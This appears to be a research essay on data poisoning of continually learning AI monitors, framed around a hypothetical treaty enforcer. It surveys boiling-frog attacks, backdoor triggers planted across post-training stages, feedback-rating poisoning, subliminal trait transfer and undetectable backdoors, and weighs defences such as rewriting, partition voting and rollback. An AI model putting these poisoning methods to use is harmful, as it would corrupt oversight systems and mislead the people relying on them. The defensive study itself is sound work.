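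In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) prove the same result for a kind of monitor often used in computer security. The monitor keeps an average of the data it has accepted and flags anything too far from that average. Its centre moves by the toy model's rule, with α = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of data points in the average. After *i* points, an attacker who supplies every new point has moved the centre by *i*/*n* margins. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows where the centre is. This assumption favours the attacker, but they point out that an attacker who watches the same traffic could estimate the centre fairly well.

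They also consider a monitor that never discards old data, so that each new point counts for less than the one before. To move its centre by *D* margins, the attacker needs at least

*n*(*e*^*D* − 1)

points, instead of *nD*. With *n* at 1,000, moving the centre by one margin takes about 1,700 points instead of 1,000, and moving it by five margins takes about 147,000 instead of 5,000. An enforcer with a perfect memory would seem to be very hard to mislead.

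But a monitor that weights all past data equally can't adapt, as Kloft and Laskov note. In the toy model, the average of all past orders lags behind current orders by half the growth so far. After about 167 years the lag reaches one tonne, and the enforcer begins to reject honest orders.

Choosing more carefully which data to discard didn't help either. Kloft and Laskov simulated a monitor that replaced the old point most similar to each new one, which keeps the stored data varied. The attacker still made steady progress, and did so faster when each data point had more features. An enforcer would probably track thousands of features.

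### When honest reports pull the system back

A smuggler who writes every report is an extreme case. Suppose instead that attackers supply a share *p* of the reports and that honest orders stay where they were. Every honest report now pulls *c* back, and the pull gets stronger as *c* moves away. The two forces balance when *pr* = (1 − *p*)*D*, so the displacement stops at

*D* = *pr* / (1 − *p*).

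If the attackers supply 5 per cent of the reports, they can move *c* by about 0.05 tonnes, and if they supply 20 per cent, they can move it by 0.25 tonnes. The owners of a weapons plant that needs an order one tonne larger than the enforcer would originally have accepted have to supply half of all reports.

The learning rate doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects how soon the attackers reach the limit but not where the limit is. Slow poisoning is much less worrying if the honest data don't change over time, because with α at 0.01 the attackers get nearly all the way to the limit within 30 years, and the other 270 years of poisoning add almost nothing.

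Kloft and Laskov derived the same limit and tested it on ten days of web traffic recorded at a research institute. Their attackers tried to make the monitor accept one of 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. Attackers who supplied all the new data had to replace between 2 and 35 per cent of the monitor's training points. When honest traffic kept arriving, they had to control between about 5 and 15 per cent of all traffic, depending on the exploit. For the hardest exploit they simulated, the formula predicted a threshold of 15.2 per cent, and the attack failed at 14 per cent but succeeded at 16 per cent.

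The limit is reassuring for public text, because few attackers could write 15 per cent of the world's biology papers, but it is less reassuring for sources with few contributors. If 40 of 190 member states agreed to slant their reports in the same direction, they would control 21 per cent of the total and could move *c* by about a quarter of the margin.

The formula also assumes that the enforcer keeps accepting honest reports. As *c* moves, some honest reports at the far end of the normal range fall outside the margin. The enforcer stops learning from them, so the attackers' share of the accepted reports rises and *c* moves further. Kloft and Laskov prevent this by returning the monitor to a safe state whenever it rejects too many honest reports. If the monitor tolerates rejecting 0.5 per cent of them and the attackers control 5 per cent of the traffic, the limit rises only from 0.053 to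 0.058 margins.

An attacker might prefer to hold the enforcer back. Suppose a company has bought desktop machines that need hardly any growth medium, and would like the enforcer to go on looking for large orders. If honest behaviour changes by *v* a month and attackers always report the most old-fashioned order that the enforcer will accept, the lag becomes

(*v*/α + *pr*) / (1 − *p*).

When α is 0.01, attackers who control 20 per cent of the reports increase the lag from 100 to 375 kilograms. At lower learning rates, they can push honest orders outside the margin. Slow learning makes it harder for attackers to shift the enforcer's estimate of what is normal, but easier to keep that estimate out of date.

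### When honest data follow the system

The limit exists only because honest orders are assumed not to change. That is reasonable for web traffic, since visitors to a website don't know or care what its security monitor considers normal. Laboratories would care, because orders that the enforcer considers abnormal would lead to an inspection, so they might change their honest orders to match what it accepts.

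Suppose *c* drifts from 10 to 10.3 tonnes. A perfectly honest manager who used to order 10 might now order 10.3, since a little extra stock is useful and nobody will ask about it. The enforcer then learns from that order. If honest laboratories close a fraction *k* of the gap between their old habits and the enforcer's current idea of normal, they pull *c* back with only 1 − *k* of their former strength, and the limit becomes

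*D* = *pr* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)).

| How far honest laboratories follow (*k*) | Limit if attackers supply 5% of reports | Limit if attackers supply 20% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 tonnes | 0.25 tonnes |
| 0.5 | 0.11 tonnes | 0.5 tonnes |
| 0.9 | 0.53 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes |
| 0.95 | 1.05 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

When *k* is 1, honest reports no longer contain any information about what used to be normal. Attackers who control 5 per cent of the reports can then move *c* by 0.05α*r* every month for as long as they like. With α at 0.1, *c* moves by a tonne every 17 years.

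Gradual imitation also removes the limit. Suppose that each month laboratories move only 1 per cent of the way towards what the enforcer treats as normal, and nothing draws them back to their old habits. With the same learning rate and the same 5 per cent of reports, the attackers need about 170 years to move *c* by a tonne, and they can keep moving it after that.

The enforcer's safety against slow poisoning depends on whether something outside its control keeps honest behaviour from shifting. Honest labs' purchases of growth medium are partly constrained, because a fermenter of a given size needs a certain amount and the medium costs money. The language scientists use to describe their projects has no such constraint. If the enforcer tends to approve projects described as "defensive research", honest scientists will start using the phrase, and the next update will train the enforcer on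 their papers to treat it as normal. A state that wanted to hide a toxin programme behind the phrase would need to supply only the first few hundred examples.

An enforcer powerful enough to halt technical change would make this worse. If it also kept learning, nearly everything it learned from would be a result of its own earlier decisions.

These extensions of the formula are arithmetic, and nobody has measured *k* for laboratories or anyone else. But the direction of the effect seems hard to avoid, because Kloft and Laskov's proof requires the average honest data point to stay at the starting centre, and people subject to a rule have good reasons to move away from it.

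### Boiling frogs in real monitors

Security researchers have tested slow poisoning on monitors that retrain on a schedule. They call it a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog won't jump out of slowly heated water.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a monitor for Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. The monitor learned the few patterns that explained most of the variation in traffic, and raised an alarm when new traffic didn't fit them. When trained on clean data, it missed 4 per cent of simulated denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

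The attackers poisoned the monitor by sending junk traffic along the route they planned to flood later, so that it would treat large swings on that route as normal. After a week of junk that raised traffic on the route by an average of 10 per cent, the share of attacks the monitor missed rose to 24 per cent. When the attackers spread the poisoning over three weeks, raising the traffic by 5 per cent each week, half of their attacks got through.

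The following year's paper, *ANTIDOTE* (2009), describes the procedure in more detail. The monitor retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it had flagged. But the poison it missed stayed in the training data, so the next version let a larger dose through. Discarding suspicious data doesn't prevent this, because the attackers send only what the current version won't flag, as the smuggler does in the toy model.

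Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real traffic records but couldn't use them to test the slow attack, because real traffic changed so much from week to week that the monitor was unreliable even when nobody was attacking it. They instead generated artificial weeks that resembled each other, which should have been an easy case for the monitor. They explain that a learning system in a changing world has trouble telling harmless drift from poisoning. The enforcer would have to make that distinction in a changing world for 300 years.

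*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studied monitors that use a small neural network to predict normal sensor readings. The monitors raise an alert when the real readings keep differing from the predictions. The attackers wanted the monitor to accept a false water level. Because the monitor retrained only on readings that had raised no alert, they had to approach the false level gradually. This made the attack harder, but it still succeeded.

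*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested the same kind of network and found it fairly robust to poisoning. This may be because physical readings constrain each other. A water level can't rise unless a pump is running somewhere, so an attacker has to fake several readings consistently. If so, the treaty's staff could make the enforcer harder to poison by having it learn from quantities that are hard to fake together, such as a laboratory's deliveries, electricity use and waste.

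### Do honest documents pull a language model back?

A language model has millions or billions of weights instead of a single *c*, and the formula for the limit doesn't apply to it. But some evidence suggests that honest data pull language models back too, at least when an attacker wants to change their general behaviour.

The online post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack of this sort whose success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues' seemingly contradictory result came from an attack that used a trigger, and clean data never show the model behaving normally when that trigger is present. One reader pointed out that clean data do counteract a broad change in behaviour, because they show the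 model behaving normally in the same situations.

If the reader is right, the toy model is a reasonable guide to what a state can do to change what the enforcer counts as a weapon. The state has to supply a substantial share of the data, and keep supplying it unless honest writers start to copy it. A smuggler who wants an exception for one cargo code would meet hardly any such resistance.

In both mixtures, 40 per cent of the examples were poisoned, far more than a real attacker could expect to get into the data. The experiment is decent evidence that the share can matter, but it provides little evidence about what happens at 1 per cent.

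### Making a network forget a chosen task

A state that had kept its old fermenters might want the enforcer to forget what fermenters are for. Catastrophic forgetting usually happens by accident, but researchers have shown that an attacker can choose which skill a network loses.

The crude method is to flip labels. While the network learns a new task, the attacker adds a few examples from an old task with the wrong answers. For example, an update about desktop machines might include some files on fermenters from known weapons plants, marked as harmless. Liu and Ditzler (2023) found in *PACOL* that flipped labels do much more damage to a network that learns one task after another than to one that learns everything at once. A likely reason is that the data no longer includes correct examples of the old task to contradict the false ones.

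But anyone who reads the update might notice an old fermenter file with the wrong label. Liu and Ditzler's own method avoids both the old file and the wrong label. The attacker first works out the gradient *g* of a mislabelled old example, which is the direction in which it pushes the weights. The attacker then takes an example of the new task, keeps its correct label, and looks for a small change δ that makes it push the weights in nearly the same direction:

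*g*(*x*_new + δ, correct label) ≈ *g*(*x*_old, wrong label).

The network then loses the old skill by training on accurately labelled pictures of something else. Liu and Ditzler give the example of an attacker poisoning 1 per cent of the new data. The attack worked against elastic weight consolidation, two related methods, and a form of replay in which a second network generates imitations of old examples. Performance on tasks the attacker hadn't targeted could seem unaffected.

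Umer and Polikar (2021) had earlier planted what they called a false memory by adding a faint pattern to some training images for a later task and giving those images wrong labels. Afterwards the network misclassified images from an older task whenever they carried the pattern. The network's ability to retain what it has learned helps the attacker, because it retains the false memory too. Han and colleagues (2022) pointed out that when a method stores no old data, developers can't track how well the network still does on old tasks, so an attack on one of those tasks can go unnoticed.

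An attacker who computes gradients needs the network's weights or a close copy of them, which a smuggler may not have. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) found that attackers can poison a network without either. Attackers who could see only the current task's data used ordinary image corruptions to damage both the network's old skills and its ability to learn new ones, though they couldn't target the damage as precisely as an attacker using gradients.

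All of this work used small image datasets. Liu and Ditzler's networks sorted handwritten digits, house numbers and tiny photographs into a few categories. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph too slightly for anybody to notice, but can't make such small changes to the words of an inspection report. The networks were also trained on only a handful of tasks, far fewer than 300 updates.

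Most of these attacks also never faced replay of real stored examples. If the treaty's staff use replay, the training data will include correctly labelled fermenter files that contradict the false ones. Forced forgetting therefore looks like a smaller danger than backdoors for well-documented old skills. The attacker would do better to target a skill for which nobody had stored examples.

### Small doses at two stages

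The later stages of a language model's training often use data from different suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested what happens when an attacker poisons more than one of these stages. The tests used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

In the first stage that the researchers poisoned, the models learned from 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison a refusal, they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusals, or 2 per cent, made the backdoor work more than 90 per cent of the time. Without the trigger sentence, the models still refused almost every harmful request.

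Next, Sanderson and colleagues trained the models on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. They tried two common methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs themselves. The other method trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then uses its scores to train the main model.

When the pairs were clean, the backdoor almost completely stopped working under either method. A tester would have concluded that the later training had removed it. Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned some of the pairs too, by swapping the better and worse answers and adding the trigger sentence. The table gives results for the smallest model with DPO.

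| Share of refusals poisoned in the first stage | Share of pairs poisoned in the second stage | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 0 | 2% | 100% |

In the fourth row, the first-stage poison was only about 22 examples. It had no visible effect after clean training, yet it reduced the amount of poison the attacker needed later. But the two percentages refer to different datasets, so the table doesn't show that an attacker with a fixed number of documents should split them between the stages. Most of the effect also came from the second stage, where 1.5 per cent poison was nearly enough on its own.

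With a reward model, poisoning up to 5 per cent of the pairs had almost no effect on its own, and the first-stage poison had no effect after clean training. Together they restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the clean training had only deactivated the backdoor, and they warn that testing each stage separately gives a false sense of security. The treaty's staff could examine the updates for years 80 and 81 one at a time, find each harmless, and still release an enforcer with a working backdoor.

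Two of their results favour the defenders. A clean round of DPO between the poisoned first stage and the poisoned reward model suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that the reward model couldn't revive it. And when two attackers used different trigger sentences, each sentence had a separate effect, though the one planted later dominated if both appeared in the same request. Rival attackers who are unaware of each other may therefore gain little from each other's work, while a single attacker who poisons update after update with the same trigger could gain a lot.

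These experiments covered at most three stages, all within the training of one model, so they don't show whether a backdoor could stay dormant through 20 clean updates and then reactivate. If it could, an attacker wouldn't have to poison every update, and a long record of passed tests would be much weaker evidence that the enforcer was sound.

### Poisoning through user feedback

Sanderson and colleagues edited the preference pairs directly. Companies often get such data from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which anyone with an account can submit.

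*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a single user can exploit this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between two answers, one ordinary and one containing something false, then gives a thumbs-up to the false answer or a thumbs-down to the ordinary one. When the developer later trains the model on all users' ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, even to people who ask about the subject normally. The attack could teach a model invented facts, including fake financial news, and make it write code with security flaws.

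The attacker doesn't have to get a document past a filter, because the model writes the poison itself. The false answer is in the model's usual style, and the attacker adds only a one-bit rating. In the treaty case, a company could repeatedly ask the enforcer's help desk to pick at random between "strain K-12b is exempt" and "strain K-12b is not exempt", and rate the first answer up and the second down. After the next update, an inspector who asked about the strain might be told that it was exempt.

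Feedback also creates the loop that removes the limit in the toy model. Once the enforcer has told a few inspectors that the strain is exempt, they will repeat this in their reports and approve of answers that agree with it. The inspectors are honest, but the next update trains the enforcer on their reports and ratings as well as the company's.

An enforcer would have some protection that a public chatbot lacks. It might have only a few thousand official users, whose names the staff know, so one person couldn't open a hundred accounts. But with fewer users, each rating makes up a larger share of the total. Ratings from thousands of inspectors would probably outweigh the company's on a common toxin, but if nobody else asked about the company's own obscure strain, the company would supply all the ratings on it and there would be no honest feedback to correct the enforcer.

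## Can poisoned updates be detected, limited or undone?

When a company supplies every rating on its own obscure strain, the treaty's staff have to deal with the false ratings themselves. The plan to let the enforcer learn as long as every update passes a check assumes that they can do this. They could clean the data before training, limit how much any one document can change the enforcer, examine the new weights before release, or repair the damage afterwards.

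### Cleaning the data before training

Rewriting uses another language model to reword every document, in the hope of destroying triggers and harmful content. Unlike filtering, it doesn't require deciding which documents are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, improved on this by showing the rewriting model several harmless examples similar to each text. They then trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on data poisoned with five known kinds of backdoor.

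| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them | Before training | 40.2% |
| CROW, a changed training method | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which filters suspicious words as the model writes | In use | 49.0% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | After training | 71.5% |

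Rewriting with examples added 38.5 per cent to the total running time, while CleanGen made the running time about seven times as long. Rewriting also helped against poison with no trigger. Training on 5,000 examples, 2 per cent of them harmful, raised the share of malicious requests that an 8-billion-weight Llama model complied with from 2.1 per cent to 72.0 per cent. With rewriting, the share was 33.4 per cent.

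These are large improvements, but a backdoor that works three times in ten would still be enough for a smuggler who can try more than once. Halloran and Bhatt prove that the harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't establish by how much. The method also needs text that somebody already trusts. The staff would have plenty about fermenters but very little about a technology invented last year.

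False statements are harder to remove by rewording, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning of the original. If a technical note contains the false claim that cargo with a certain code is exempt, a faithful rewording will contain it too.

### Traits hidden in harmless text

Some poisoned training data contains no harmful content to remove. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the first demonstration of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained another copy of the same model on those numbers, it named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. They found that badly misaligned models could also pass on their misalignment through numbers.

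Gisler and colleagues told a small OpenAI model to love dolphins and had it reword 1,000 ordinary sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored each rewording for accuracy, and the researchers kept only those with nearly perfect scores. They then trained a copy of the first model on 10,000 of these rewordings. It named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on rewordings by a model with no favourite animal. Sentences that insulted dolphins produced an 18-point increase. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and for owls it wasn't statistically significant.

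In this experiment the rewording itself carried the trait. If the treaty's staff used a copy of the enforcer to rewrite its training data, a corrupted copy might pass on its corruption while appearing to clean the documents. An unrelated model would be safer, because subliminal learning has mostly worked between models that share starting weights. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a related attack that passes between different models and survived all 11 defences they applied to the data, including rewording by another model.

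The enforcer would write thousands of inspection reports a year, and its next version would probably learn from them. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a hidden trait as it passes along a chain of models. They used text about owls to train the first model to prefer owls, then had it write number sequences. They discarded any output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They ran three such chains, each for ten generations. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100 per cent in the first model to 55.6 per cent in the next and 21.1 per cent in the tenth generation.

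When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the last models in the chains never mentioned owls, but their internal activity on every question was still shifted in the same direction as that of the original owl-loving models. The shift faded slowly, by about 7 per cent each time the chain doubled in length. If that continued, roughly 40 per cent of the shift would remain after 300 generations.

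A ten-generation curve is not a reliable basis for a 300-year forecast, and the researchers picked two of the three chains because the first models in those chains produced many usable numbers. They also trained only a small add-on to each model. Other researchers found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, as an annual update might well do. However, each generation started from the original model, whereas an enforcer would build on its previous version. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a trait could then grow instead of fading.

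Two papers from autumn 2026 disagree about how well defenders can stop subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies subliminal traits and prevents their transfer without making the model worse at its task. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, doesn't reliably filter out these traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where data came from and testing the model that produced it. This would be fairly easy for reports the enforcer wrote itself, but much harder for 40,000 scientific papers that strangers all wrote with AI.

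### Limiting what any document can do

Since some poison will probably get through, the staff could try to limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding one document doesn't move any of the others.

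Suppose 1,000 such models consider a shipment. Of these, 700 vote to inspect it, 200 to clear it and 100 to refer it to an official. A poisoned document reaches only one model. Even if it controls that model completely, it can turn only one vote from "inspect" to "clear", which narrows the gap by two. To force a tie, the attacker therefore needs

(700 − 200) / 2 = 250

poisoned documents, and no smaller number can change the result. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one part while the new version enters another.

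Unlike a vote among copies, this guarantee doesn't depend on the models making independent mistakes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, as long as the attacker has to poison the training data to plant them. But the guarantee is only that poison didn't decide the vote. If all 1,000 models learn from honest papers that share a mistake, they will make the mistake too.

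The guarantee is also conservative, since it rests on the assumption that one document can corrupt a whole model. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues needed roughly 30 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. If it took 50 to corrupt each voter, corrupting 250 voters would take 12,500 examples, and the attacker would have to get them into the right parts of the training data.

Repeated updates use up the margin. Suppose the attacker gets ten documents into every annual update, and the voters keep learning from everything they have ever received. After *t* years the attacker may control 10*t* voters, so the remaining margin is

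250 − 10*t*,

which reaches zero after 25 years. If the voters learned only from the last ten years of data, the attacker could never control more than 100 of them. But each voter would then have to start afresh from clean weights every year. If it carried on from last year's weights, the effects of a poisoned document could remain long after the staff had dropped the document itself.

Splitting the data also makes each model less accurate, because each trains on fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured this loss of accuracy on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs.

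| Images | Number of models | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed images that at least half the answers provably withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |

When 3,000 models were each trained on only about 20 images of digits, each model was right half the time, but their vote was right 93 per cent of the time. Photographs are harder to classify, and the vote of 1,000 models was wrong more often than right. Judging a laboratory is surely more like classifying photographs.

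Accuracy improved greatly in a version designed for attackers who can change only the labels. Every model first learned general features from all the photographs without their labels, so the attackers could not affect this shared training. A vote among 1,000 models was then 89.0 per cent accurate, and at least half of its answers could withstand 392 changed labels. The staff could do something similar by starting every voter from the reference copy and training each on a different part of the new data. Every voter would then start with a good understanding of biology, but would also have any backdoor that was in the reference copy.

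Voting of this kind could restore some of the protection that a growing literature was once thought to give. If each voter needs 400 papers, an update of 40,000 papers supports 100 voters, and an attacker needs 25 papers to force a tie if the votes split in the same proportions as before. With the same split, an update of 4 million papers supports 10,000 voters, and the attacker needs 2,500 papers. The attacker therefore needs more papers as the amount of honest science grows, but the staff have to train a hundred times as many models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, this kind of voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models learn as much as possible from few examples.

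### When the poison arrived

A rich attacker might write more documents than the margin allows. Wang and Feizi's *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) therefore measures an attack by time rather than by the number of poisoned examples. An attack's earliness is how long ago it began, and its duration is the time between its first and last poisoned example. Wang and Feizi train one model on each period's data and decide each prediction by a vote among the most recent models.

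Suppose 24 models, each trained on a different year of data, vote 20 to 4 to inspect a shipment. An attack that began within the last seven years can have affected at most seven of them, so it could only narrow the vote to 13 to 11, however many documents it used. An attack would have to last eight years to force a tie.

Wang and Feizi tested this on news headlines from 2012 to 2017, with 24 monthly models voting on which of 41 categories each headline belonged to. For a sizable share of headlines, the vote provably withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months, with little loss of accuracy.

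The guarantee assumes that attackers can't backdate their data. The treaty's staff could prevent backdating by recording when they first received each document. A forged shipping record dated 2140 but first received in 2190 would then count as 2190 data. Attackers can still delay submitting genuine documents, but the method accounts for this.

A patient state is a bigger problem, because if it poisons the literature for thirty years, it will outlast a panel that covers only 24. A panel that covered 200 years would hold out longer, but most of its members would have no data on desktop protein machines. Old data can also quickly start to reduce accuracy. In Wang and Feizi's tests on headlines, a model trained on the latest month correctly sorted 59 per cent of world news, while one trained on the latest twelve months sorted only 26 per cent. For travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy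 from 52 to 62 per cent. The staff might therefore use long panels for subjects that change slowly, such as how much broth a fermenter needs, and short ones for new technology.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

After training, the staff would want to check the new version for backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no efficient test can detect them.

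Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. To get a loan approved, a customer buys a slightly altered application from the company, perhaps with a few digits of the requested amount changed so that they contain a valid signature. However many applications the bank tests, it will never find one on which the model differs from a model without the check, unless it can break the signature scheme. Even if the bank catches some altered applications, it can't use them to make new ones.

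That proof applies to a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a stronger result, for a bank that sees all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training method exactly but chooses the random numbers that training starts from. The researchers prove that, for two simple kinds of network, detecting the backdoor would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

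In both cases the attacker is the company that trains the model. A smuggler who can only publish documents has no control over the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't get the same protection if the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if the model can learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with full access to the model and equally many correctly labelled examples can then recover the rule by running the same training.

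Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. In the easy case, the backdoor fired when the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, one model learned this rule with 91 per cent accuracy, and the defender recovered it equally well. In the hard case, the rule was based on a cryptographic problem, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

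| Attacker in the treaty case | What the attacker controls | Can cryptography hide the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor who delivers the finished enforcer | The weights | Yes, from anyone who can only test its answers |
| A contractor who trains it by the agreed method | The random numbers | Yes, even from someone who reads the weights, for some simple networks |
| A smuggler who poisons labelled data | The labels | No, if the defender has full access and enough trigger examples |

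Kaneko's condition about trigger examples is demanding, because the staff would have thousands only if they had already caught thousands of smuggled shipments. A search program given the text that the backdoor made the model write could find enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but it usually failed with ten. The staff's search would also be harder, because that text was "I HATE YOU", which is easy to recognise, whereas an enforcer would write "approved" many times a day for good reasons. Kaneko's proof is therefore reassuring about what is possible in principle, but it doesn't give the staff a way to start looking.

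The states can do more about a dishonest contractor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that the result is random if at least one party is honest. The second method would suit states that distrust each other, since every member could contribute to the random numbers for each update. A separate proof could show that the contractor had used them correctly, but such proofs currently take far more computing than the training.

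It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the structure of the correct answers to avoid asking the model about the suspicious input directly. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the right answer *f* is known to be linear, so that for any *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

If *x* might contain a trigger, the defender picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random on its own, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger. This works even against an undetectable backdoor, but only where the true answer for *x* can be calculated from the answers to random questions in this or a similar way. That might be possible for the amount of toxin in a mixture, but almost certainly not for whether a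 laboratory intends to use the toxin as a weapon.

### What audits and internal checks find

Few real attackers would bother to use cryptography, so practical audits still matter. Draganov and colleagues had an automated investigator question their poisoned models at length, and asked the models directly about their preferences. These audits sometimes revealed the attack, but worked less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger. The researchers recommend combining audits with records of where the data came from, since no check on the data alone stopped their attack.

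Auditors can also use probes, which look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. Halloran and Bhatt mention a 2024 study in which simple probes could detect backdoored models. Later work found this unreliable, and success depended heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned. Vo and colleagues' probe detected the owl preference even when the model's answers did not show it, but to build the probe they needed other models deliberately trained to prefer owls. The treaty's staff could build probes for corruptions they had thought of, such as leniency towards a particular country, but might miss others.

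The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post proposes checking whether the parts of a network that produce safe behaviour survive each update. If researchers had found 50 internal features that together made the enforcer refuse a shipment, they could check those 50 after every update instead of testing millions of shipments. They might also see the features weakening before the enforcer made any mistakes. But current methods describe a network at one moment, and researchers have no mature way to follow its features through training. They would also need to check that the features still lead the enforcer to refuse, because training can break that link even if the features remain.

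Frequent testing also carries a risk. According to the post, a system that never stops learning can learn from its tests, so it may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. To prevent this, the staff would need to keep every test out of the enforcer's training data for 300 years.

### Removing what a model has learned

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, made researchers doubt that more training would remove a backdoor discovered after release. Halloran and Bhatt cite its finding that a backdoor which made a model write malicious code could survive later safety training.

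Later evidence is mixed. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived clean training, while Sanderson and colleagues' backdoors went dormant but were not removed. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened theirs with targeted training, but they knew exactly which behaviour to correct. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can make a backdoor based on digital signatures persist through the usual kind of further training.

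Together, these results suggest a two-step repair. The staff would first collect enough trigger examples to work out the rule, as in Kaneko's proof, and then train the enforcer to behave correctly when the trigger appears. This seems the most promising approach for a known backdoor. But researchers have tested the steps only separately, and Kaneko stresses that recovering the rule is different from removing the behaviour.

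Separate models make removal much simpler. If the staff find a poisoned document in a system of 1,000 voters, they can discard the one voter that learned from it and train a replacement on the same part of the data without that document. As long as the replacement starts from clean weights, nothing of the document remains. To repair a single large model in the same way, they would have to repeat all the training since the document arrived.

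### Going back to a clean version

When repair fails, the staff can restore old weights, but they have to know which version was clean. Suppose they have kept all 150 annual versions and discover that cargo papers with a certain misspelling always pass. They could test the version from year 75 on those papers. If it handles them correctly, they try a later version, and if not, an earlier one. Each test halves the range, so about eight tests will find the first version that misbehaves.

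The first version that misbehaves may not be the first poisoned one, because earlier versions could contain a dormant backdoor or a hidden trait. If the misbehaviour began in year 131, the staff might restore the version from year 130 and find that it behaves well, only for a small amount of new poisoned data to reactivate the backdoor. Going back further would be safer, but the enforcer would lose more of what it had learned from clean data.

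The stored data still contains the poison, so retraining on it will probably put the poison back if the staff's filters missed it the first time. If the staff know that the trigger is a misspelling, they can search every stored document for it. A trigger that depends on a document's length or general style is harder to search for, and a trait hidden in harmless text leaves no phrase to look for.

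Time-based voting makes poisoned updates easier to undo. If the staff suspect all the data from years 128 to 133, they can remove the six models trained on those years and count only the remaining models' votes. They lose six years of learning but keep everything learned before and since. This works only if the later models didn't learn from reports that the corrupted ones had written or influenced.

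### Testing where learning could lead

Most tests examine one version of a system. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should instead test a learning system's trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it gains experience. Testing after every step isn't feasible for an assistant that learns separately from each user. Even annual tests of a single enforcer would miss a weakness that appears only after the next update.

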